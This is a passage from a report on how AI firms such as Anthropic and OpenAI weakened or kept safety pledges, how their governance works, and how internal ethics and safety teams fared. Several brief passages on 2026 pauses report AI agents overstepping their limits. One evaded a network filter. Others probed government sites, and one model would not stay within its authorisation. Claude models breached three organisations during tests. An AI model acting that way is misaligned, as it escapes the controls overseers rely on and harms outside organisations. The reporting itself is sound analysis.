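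OpenAI had already given itself a similar way out in April 2025. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Both firms now tie their caution to what their competitors do, which fits the argument that competition makes even a sincere firm less willing to wait.

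A law such as California's SB 53 can give more force to a safety framework, but only to the one the firm submits under it. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected in October 2026 that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its scaling policy and had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both this document and the February change as necessary for flexibility.

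### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short, signed attack on the company. The center had also published the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

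The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Several had long campaigned against the race to build superintelligence, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Others wanted the opposite, such as Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

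Nathan Lambert, who advocates open-weight models, decided not to sign the statement. He agreed that Anthropic was seeking power and failing to acknowledge the risks it creates, but found the statement "too strong for my taste" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that numerous safety groups agreed in private but stayed away because they feared for their relationships with Anthropic or their future funding. He wrote that the company had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

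Nobody can check this claim while the groups stay anonymous, and Hendrycks had a reason to make support for his statement look wider than it was. But if he is right, outsiders should give less weight to the silence or praise of safety groups that might need Anthropic's money. An academic with a permanent post could sign at little risk, so the list may reflect who could safely criticise Anthropic as much as who wanted to.

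The number and variety of signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the statement combines several charges and people signed for different reasons. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, although he left in 2025. Another, Verdon, objects that Anthropic might force safety rules on everyone else, not that it breaks its own, according to Dellinger. His signature is therefore poor evidence for the charge that Anthropic weakened its safeguards. That charge rests on the policy itself, which anyone can read.

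Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic confirms in its share prospectus that it is pursuing AI that improves itself, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects that this does not match the company's image. Anthropic did weaken its pledges in February, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since it published the new policy and its chief scientist discussed it with TIME.

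The charge about lobbying is partly right. According to Exame, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic resisted SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and a bill called the AEGIS Act. But Anthropic gave the amended SB 1047 lukewarm support and endorsed SB 53. Critics have a stronger example in a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

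The conclusion of *The MisAnthropic Statement* is the hardest part to assess because the signatories did not define a safe AI company and offered no test of Anthropic's models. Few leading developers would qualify if a safe company is one that won't build self-improving AI until it knows how to control it, though Anthropic might well qualify if the term means a company more careful than its rivals. The statement singles out Anthropic because the company sells itself as the safe one. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to a higher standard, but it is not evidence that the company is more dangerous than the others.

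In October, Amodei had answered many of these charges in a long public reply to Calvin. He repeated his "Race to the Top" argument and admitted some mistakes, including the handling of the draft bill. He also said the company's costly acts for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's complaints.

On the day of its listing, Anthropic made a new promise to pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Read literally, this is stronger than the February policy, because it does not depend on Anthropic being in the lead. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A written policy is a better guide to what a company will do than a speech on the day it sells its shares, so outsiders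 could not rely on the new promise until Anthropic put it into the policy.

### What the firms gave up in 2026

The sacrifices Amodei listed included strict filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited a gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund, which would be worth roughly $75 billion at the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation. A gift that large is strong evidence that the founders are not motivated only by money, but it is little help in judging whether they would stop training a dangerous model, which is what the 2023 promise was about. The pauses and delays of 2026 are more direct evidence on that question.

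| Act | Length | What stopped | Trigger | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, with the largest training run on hold until August 28 | Some training of its latest models | Attack on Hugging Face in July | None visible |
| OpenAI's September pause | No end date given | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Agents evading controls or probing government sites | Unclear |
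| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Release planned for October | Public release | Poor results in internal tests | Some, amount unknown |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Followed breaches of three organisations | None visible |
| Claude Mythos held back | About two months until a similar model went on general sale | General release | Internal tests | Some, amount unknown |

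OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date its largest run resumed. Less than a week after that date, on September 3, OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The pause must have taken some staff time and may have delayed later models. But self-interest alone could explain both the pause and OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security work.

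The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent in training that got around a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, an incident pushed OpenAI to act, but it chose to stop much more than the affected training run.

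OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of good faith. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had not harmed an outsider, and a less careful firm might have released it. The news came out through a newspaper report, which makes it less likely that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity, though companies also leak stories that flatter them.

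OpenAI's decision to shelve the product may be weaker evidence of sincerity than the earlier odds calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, another public accident after the attack on Hugging Face could have been disastrous for OpenAI, so even an opportunist had more reason than usual to hold back. In the earlier calculation, shelving a product multiplied the odds of sincerity by 6. If fear of a second scandal made an opportunist three times as likely to shelve one, the odds would only double. Second, OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and by late October thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost a few months of extra sales rather than a product.

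Anthropic's summer pause resembles OpenAI's in August. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise). It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause did not visibly delay its products.

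Anthropic was also not consistently candid about these breaches. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals, but then retreated from this claim. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos in April is the clearest case of a firm acting before an accident. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the delay came when Anthropic's leaders "felt they were leading the pack". The delay is therefore consistent with both the weaker policy of February and the stronger one of 2023. It shows that Anthropic will give up some sales when it is ahead, but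 not what it would do if it were behind a competitor.

Anthropic also lost business over a different principle. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, its negotiations with the Pentagon broke down because it would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Refusing alone could still achieve much of what Anthropic wanted, since Claude would then not do those things, but it believed that pausing alone would achieve little. The two decisions are consistent with a firm that accepts losses when it thinks they will make a difference, though this leaves the firm to judge when they will.

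### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures that are meant to let others stop the firms' leaders from abandoning a promise.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' profits with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that Anthropic warned investors that such decisions might lower the value of their shares. But the law does not require directors to choose safety. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public cannot sue if they think a model is too dangerous.

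Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him.

The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, which effectively lets them choose the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide and Amodei cannot decide alone. The founders' majority protects them from investors who want faster growth, but it would also stop investors who wanted more caution from imposing it.

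The founders can also abolish the trust, but according to NPR this would take the approval of all seven and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, so a single founder could block it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. thezvi reached a similar conclusion from the prospectus. He added that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which should give more votes to those with less to gain from a high share price.

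Most of the people involved still have a lot to lose from a delay. When Anthropic went public, each founder held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times, so personal greed may matter less than one would expect from these sums. But founders who plan to give the money to good causes can also persuade themselves that a higher share price serves humanity.

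The trust has yet to show that it would overrule the founders. In February 2026, it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Gadinis thinks that agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay Mythos, but a disagreement would be a harder test. thezvi thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* named its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither made his career in AI research.

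OpenAI has already had such a disagreement. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits and were legally free to dismiss him. Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned valuable equity pressed for his return, and five days later he was back. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Anthropic's legal structure is different, but its trustees would face the same kind of pressure from staff and investors, and much more money would be at stake.

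OpenAI adopted a new structure in October 2025, which it described in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The foundation initially held only about 26% of the shares, so its power comes from these special rights. Its safety committee can order the company to halt a release. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors must consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding safety and security questions.

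On paper, this gives the foundation more power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses only a majority of the board. But when the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so to overrule the company, most of them would have had to reverse decisions of their own board.

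## What do internal ethics and safety teams do, and when do they change a product?

A foundation or trust can replace a firm's leaders, but it rarely sees a product until others have made most of the decisions about it. Responsible-AI teams and frontier safety teams work much closer to those decisions. How much they can change a product depends largely on when they learn about it and who can overrule them.

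### One product, from idea to launch

Suppose a firm wants to build a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. The product manager, who decides what the product should do and when it should be ready, describes the idea to the responsible-AI team. The team advises that the chatbot should explain labels but send anyone who mentions symptoms to a doctor. A change at this stage takes almost no work, but the product manager can ignore the advice. Outsiders will probably never see the record of that advice, which is an email or an altered line in a design document.

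The team then writes a risk assessment, which describes who could be harmed, how likely this is and what would prevent it. The team might warn, for example, that the chatbot could miss a dangerous combination of drugs. A manager can usually accept the risk and carry on, but the firm now has a dated document showing that it knew about the risk. A regulator or a court might later demand to see that document.

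Once the chatbot works, the team tests it with 1,000 questions in English and the same questions in Spanish. The chatbot gets 20 wrong in English and 50 wrong in Spanish. The head of the product group may reply that real customers ask easier questions, or promise to fix the problem after launch. Unless the firm decided beforehand how many wrong answers were too many, no rule requires it to delay the launch, however worrying the result. The firm also chooses which results, if any, to publish.

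A required sign-off gives the team more power, because the chatbot cannot launch until a named person approves it. If that person refuses, the product manager must fix the fault or ask a senior executive to overrule them, and either choice should leave a record. If the team has a veto, nobody in charge of the product can overrule it. The chief executive or the board usually can, and they can replace whoever holds the veto. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has this kind of power at board level. When a veto stops a product before launch, the public sees no sign of it, though the firm's files may contain plenty of evidence.

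### What staff said they could do

Most of the staff whom researchers interviewed between 2018 and 2023 could advise and test but could not stop a launch. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd used interviews and fieldwork to study "ethics owners", the people technology firms make responsible for ethical problems. They argued that three common beliefs in Silicon Valley limited what these people could do: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people rise on merit, and that the market should decide.

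For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019 about how their firms organised responsible-AI work. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Firms most commonly acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some staff used this in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. In several cases, a firm set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

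Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that there were more official ethics jobs but that the people in them had little authority. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with current or former responsible AI workers, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars. Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff could not require changes before a launch. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the release. One woman said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

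Two further obstacles came from how the firms managed all their employees. Firms rewarded employees for hitting numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, and engineers wanted a similar target for fairness. They would ask whether a score of 80% or 85% was enough, and often nobody could say. Firms also reorganised their teams frequently (one intern had three bosses in three months), which broke up the personal relationships that the ethics staff relied on.

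Engineers, who build the products, can also struggle to act on ethical concerns. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected the concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, including people outside the technology industry. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because their jobs were insecure and partly because of what their employers rewarded. Widder and his colleagues concluded that engineers needed collective power more than further help in spotting problems.

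These studies identify obstacles well, but they can't show how common each one is. The samples were small, and Rakova's and Ali's teams found some interviewees through other people's recommendations. Frustrated people may also be more eager to talk. But Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so some of the worst or best cases may be missing.

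### Decoupling and ethics washing

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while the daily work carries on separately. Sociologists call this separation decoupling, and it offers a general explanation for why a firm would pay for an ethics or safety team and then give it so little power. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who announces a reform but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

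Decoupling can take two forms. The firm with the medicines chatbot might require a review of every health product, while the product group calls its chatbot an "information tool" and skips the review. Or the group might complete the review and still launch a chatbot that gives worse answers in Spanish. In this second form, people follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Ali and colleagues expected AI ethics to be prone to this because the results are so hard to measure. An outsider who checked only that the review had taken place would miss this failure.

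Decoupling can happen without anyone being dishonest. Ethics washing is the harsher charge that a firm uses ethics principles, teams or language for its reputation without changing its decisions. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of a firm that publishes an ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. From outside, a sincere firm that has failed to carry out its principles can look the same as one that never intended to. How leaders respond when staff point out the gap is better evidence, though it is usually private.

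In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that firms use ethics as a façade, but objected to critics who therefore dismiss ethics itself as a façade. She argued that people need moral reasoning to say what is wrong with a firm's conduct and to judge whether a law or an internal rule would improve it. Her argument defends moral reasoning and does not show that any particular corporate team is useful. The interviews by Ali and colleagues offer some evidence that such teams can be. They found that ethics staff did get changes made, but inconsistently, because the changes depended on individual persuasion.

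### What has changed since 2023

Responsible AI work has become more formal since the early interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. The older studies mostly described individuals who improvised, while those from 2023 onwards more often found specialised jobs, regular fairness tests, internal audits and mandatory checklists. At some firms, managers had begun to judge employees partly on how well they documented their work.

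Power and resources have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that firms gave responsible AI a lower priority than their other AI work, and recent papers still described too few staff and too little time. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, which gives them an interest in the industry's reputation, but their conclusion is unflattering to the industry.

The evidence that awareness of AI ethics has grown is fairly good. Early and late studies in the review could differ simply because researchers talked to different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Whether products have improved is much less clear, because most of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

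Ethics staff often have to persuade product managers, who feel less powerful than their colleagues imagine. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards their superiors had set, not as deciding what was ethical. Some, usually at larger firms, assumed that other teams had already dealt with ethical issues. If engineers leave ethics to the product manager, and the product manager leaves it to executives or specialists, a fault can reach the public without anyone having decided to accept it.

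Most survey respondents had done something, but cheap precautions were more common than difficult tests.

| What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taken training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited a generative AI tool | 25.4% |
| Tried to make the system misbehave | 14.2% |
| None of the listed actions | 19.8% |

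These percentages are weak evidence about firms such as OpenAI, because only about a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, and many may have used generative AI at work without building it. Google paid for the study, although that does not obviously explain the low figures.

Smith and colleagues also found that respondents with a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of trying to make a system misbehave. The difference in how common such tests were would be smaller. If 5 in 100 respondents without a policy ran them, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43 in 100 with a policy did, which is less than nine times as many. The finding doesn't prove that writing a policy leads to testing, since a firm that already wanted the tests would be more likely to write the policy. But it fits the interviews, in which managers said they needed their superiors' backing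 before they could do anything that slowed a launch.

Better procedures won't help much if staff think they don't apply to them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers set out to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). After sitting in on its meetings for several months in 2023, they concluded that the more pressing problem was disconnect and resistance among the staff who were supposed to use these tools. The study covered only one organisation, but the researchers could watch people at work instead of relying on interviewees' memories.

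A problem can also bother people without leading to a change. In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

Outside pressure can give a team leverage it lacks. According to Deng and colleagues, staff often won support by pointing to existing or expected laws. Work on explaining AI decisions also progressed when managers could see that customers wanted it. A hospital that refuses to buy the medicines chatbot until its Spanish improves may therefore achieve more than the responsible-AI team could alone. But when a harm falls on people who are neither customers nor protected by a law, the team can rely only on persuasion.

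### When "ethics" became "safety"

A team's name affects which problems people expect it to handle. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it. In 2024, "ethics" appeared seven times and "safe" or "safety" appeared 687 times. OpenAI's research publications used ethics vocabulary somewhat more often, in 31 of 180, perhaps because academic readers and co-authors expected it.

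Counting words can mislead. The word "policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 articles, but mostly in its technical sense of the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action. One 2024 article mentioned ethics only because OpenAI's new compliance chief had the word in his job title when he worked at Uber. But Wilfley and colleagues also read the articles that mentioned ethics and found that most of the mentions were in passing, so their main finding does not depend on the counts alone.

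They argue that talk of safety favours technical staff and leaves out social scientists and the communities that AI affects. Their conclusion that OpenAI engaged in ethics washing is harder to accept. A firm that hardly uses the word "ethics" is not obviously using it to improve its reputation, though it could use "safety" that way. The articles also can't show what OpenAI's teams were doing, since staff may have worked on bias or privacy under another name.

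In practice, "safety" and "ethics" have come to suggest different jobs. A safety team would ask whether the medicines chatbot could help someone make a poison, or whether a clever user could get around its restrictions. An ethics team would more likely ask why Spanish speakers get worse answers, and whether a company should be giving medical advice by chatbot at all. Neither list is complete, and a company that tests only for fairness or only for hacking ability won't learn about the other.

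The difference also means that the practitioner studies reveal little about frontier safety teams, whose work outsiders know mainly from what the firms publish. According to Deng and colleagues, the tasks that researchers had studied most were fairness testing, explaining how models reach their results, and documentation, which are all typical work for a responsible-AI team.

Frontier safety teams may have an advantage if their firm's safety framework sets a clear numerical threshold, because a team that finds a dangerous ability in a model can then point to a rule the firm's leaders approved. The engineers who asked for a fairness score wanted this kind of rule.

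Quantified methods also have a drawback. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that their dominance pushes aside what people know from their own experience of harm. He includes model cards, which are short standard reports on how a model performs, among these methods. A numerical limit may help a team stop a launch over a harm, but only if someone has chosen to measure that harm.

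### Where the team sits

A firm can keep its specialists in one central team, place them inside product teams, or do both. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study of 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company, calls product teams "vertical" and central teams "horizontal". The table compares the likely strengths of each arrangement.

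| | Central team | Specialists in product groups | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Higher, if it reports to someone outside the product groups | Lower, if the head of the product decides their pay and promotion | Depends on who decides the specialists' pay and promotion |
| Product knowledge | More general, and often late | Detailed and early | Specialists can pass it to the centre |
| Authority | Strong only with a required sign-off or veto | Mostly persuasion | Specialists can take a dispute to the centre |
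| Exposure to deadlines | Indirect | Direct | Direct for specialists, indirect for the centre |

A central team's main weakness is its size. Suppose it has six reviewers who each work 46 weeks a year and spend two weeks on every review. They can complete 138 reviews a year, so at a firm with 500 launches a year, nearly three quarters will go unreviewed. The team has to choose the riskiest products, and product groups have a reason to describe theirs as harmless. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He also said he had never needed the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

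A central team can also make everyone else feel less responsible. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that he trusted that "my colleagues have already approved this". Specialists inside a product group are harder to overlook and can give advice while changes are still easy to make. But they have to work within the group's schedule and budget, and may hesitate to delay a launch that their bonuses depend on.

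The hybrid looks best in theory, and it has some support from research on privacy, an older problem with similar politics. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who recommended that firms put privacy on the board's agenda, appoint a senior specialist to lead the work, and build up expertise inside business units. That is a reasonable model for AI, but it hasn't been properly tested there. A hybrid can also fail badly if the central team and the specialists each assume that the other is checking products.

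A safety team's place in the organization matters less than what happens when it disagrees with a product group. If a firm moves its central team into product groups but still requires sign-off from outside them, the team may learn more about the products and lose little authority. If the firm drops that requirement, the specialists will have to rely on persuasion, however many of them it still employs.

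### Products that a review stopped or changed

Some reviews have clearly affected products. In *Money, mimicry and mind control*, Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat biases about race and gender. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system, and Microsoft had restricted software that imitates people's voices. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also withdraw features that supposedly inferred a person's emotions from their face.

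These cases show that review can lead a firm to give up sales. They do not show that ethics staff had a veto, because Reuters reported that panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions. The stories also came from the firms' own ethics chiefs, who were unlikely to volunteer times when a panel had ignored them.

The same uncertainty affects the most prominent decisions of 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos after internal tests. The tests evidently mattered, but an outsider can't tell from these decisions whether a safety team refused to approve the model or executives read the results and decided. If executives decided, they could choose differently next time, even with the same team and the same results.

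Cases are hard to find partly because customers don't notice when a product never launches. Microsoft's decision on emotion recognition became public because people were already using the feature. If a reviewer had stopped the feature at the design stage, Microsoft would have had little reason to mention it. Confidentiality agreements keep many employees quiet, and researchers usually have to hide the names of firms and products to protect those who do talk.

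Even a complete list of blocked products could mislead. Suppose one firm's team joins every project at the start, changes 20 out of 100 products and never has to block any. Another firm's team arrives just before launch and blocks three. The second team looks stronger if only blocked products are counted, although the first probably prevented more harm. But a team that is too timid to object would also block no products.

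A firm could clear up much of this, without naming products, by publishing how many launches its ethics and safety teams reviewed, how many they changed or delayed, and how often an executive overruled them. The last figure would be the most useful, if outsiders could check it, because it would show how the firm behaves when its managers want to sell a product that its own experts want to stop.

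## What happened when firms cut or reorganised these teams?

Firms rarely publish how often executives overrule their ethics or safety staff, so outsiders mostly learn about a team's standing when the firm shrinks it, closes it or gives it a new boss. Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each did at least one of these between 2020 and 2026. Most said the work would continue elsewhere in the company, which was sometimes true.

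### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led about a dozen researchers at Google who studied harms such as bias. The team could publish research and advise product groups, but had no formal power to stop a launch. In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they learn from internet text, and their tendency to produce fluent nonsense. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

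Gebru set conditions for doing so, such as learning who had objected, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a date to leave. On December 2 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said she had not resigned but had been fired. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that Google had received it for review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at equally short notice. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three other papers, which makes the staff's account more believable.

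Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. The day before dismissing her, Google had moved the team into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice president. That May, Croak said the centre would double to 200 researchers.

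Google planned to increase the number of staff working on responsible AI, but it had also removed both leaders of the team after a dispute about research that criticised an important new technology. Headcount doesn't capture the effect of such a dispute, because 200 researchers who avoid awkward subjects may achieve less than a dozen who address them.

### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, 2022

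Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, which had fewer than 20 people. The team was unusually free to publish unflattering findings about Twitter's products. In 2021 it found that the software that cropped users' photographs slightly favoured women and white people, and Twitter largely stopped automatic cropping on phones. It also found that Twitter's recommendation algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it studied.

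Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On November 4 he laid off about half of its staff, including all but one member of the ethics team. He said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Former members announced on Twitter that the team was gone. Twitter named no successor, and comparable studies stopped appearing.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2023

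Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and a separate ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the ethics and society team peaked at about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven, mostly by moving people to other groups. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work moving into product groups.

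Five months later Microsoft eliminated the remaining jobs as part of 10,000 layoffs. Remaining staff told Platformer that this left nobody to turn the central office's principles into product designs. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product groups and the central office. In May 2023 it said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. A year later it reported more than 400.

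These figures support Microsoft's account, but they come from Microsoft and depend on what counts as working on responsible AI. If 120 of the 350 worked on it full time and the other 230 spent a quarter of their week on it, the company would have had the equivalent of about 178 full-time staff. If the part-timers spent only a tenth of their week on it, the figure would be 143. An outsider cannot tell whether transferred staff kept doing the old work or merely kept an interest in it.

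### Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023

Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems such as biased training data. According to press reports, the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act. Layoffs weakened it in 2023, and that November The Information reported that Meta had broken it up, moving most of its members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company.

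The move may have brought some staff closer to the products that most needed attention. But their new managers' main job was to release generative AI in competition with OpenAI and Google, and Meta did not explain who could overrule those managers.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team and its missing chips, 2023–24

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than all of humanity. OpenAI said such systems might kill or enslave people and that it had no solution yet. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power AI researchers need to run experiments.

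Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to that. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. A New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

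The wording of the promise gave OpenAI considerable flexibility. If the computing power it had secured by July 2023 was 100 units, it owed this research 20 units by July 2027. At an even pace, the team would have received about 4 units in the ten months it existed. But one of Kahn's sources pointed out that OpenAI could also have given 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that reading, the team's small share did not yet break the promise. OpenAI could still have kept the promise after closing the team by giving the chips to other researchers working on the same problem, but it would have had to increase its spending enormously on a subject that no longer had a dedicated team.

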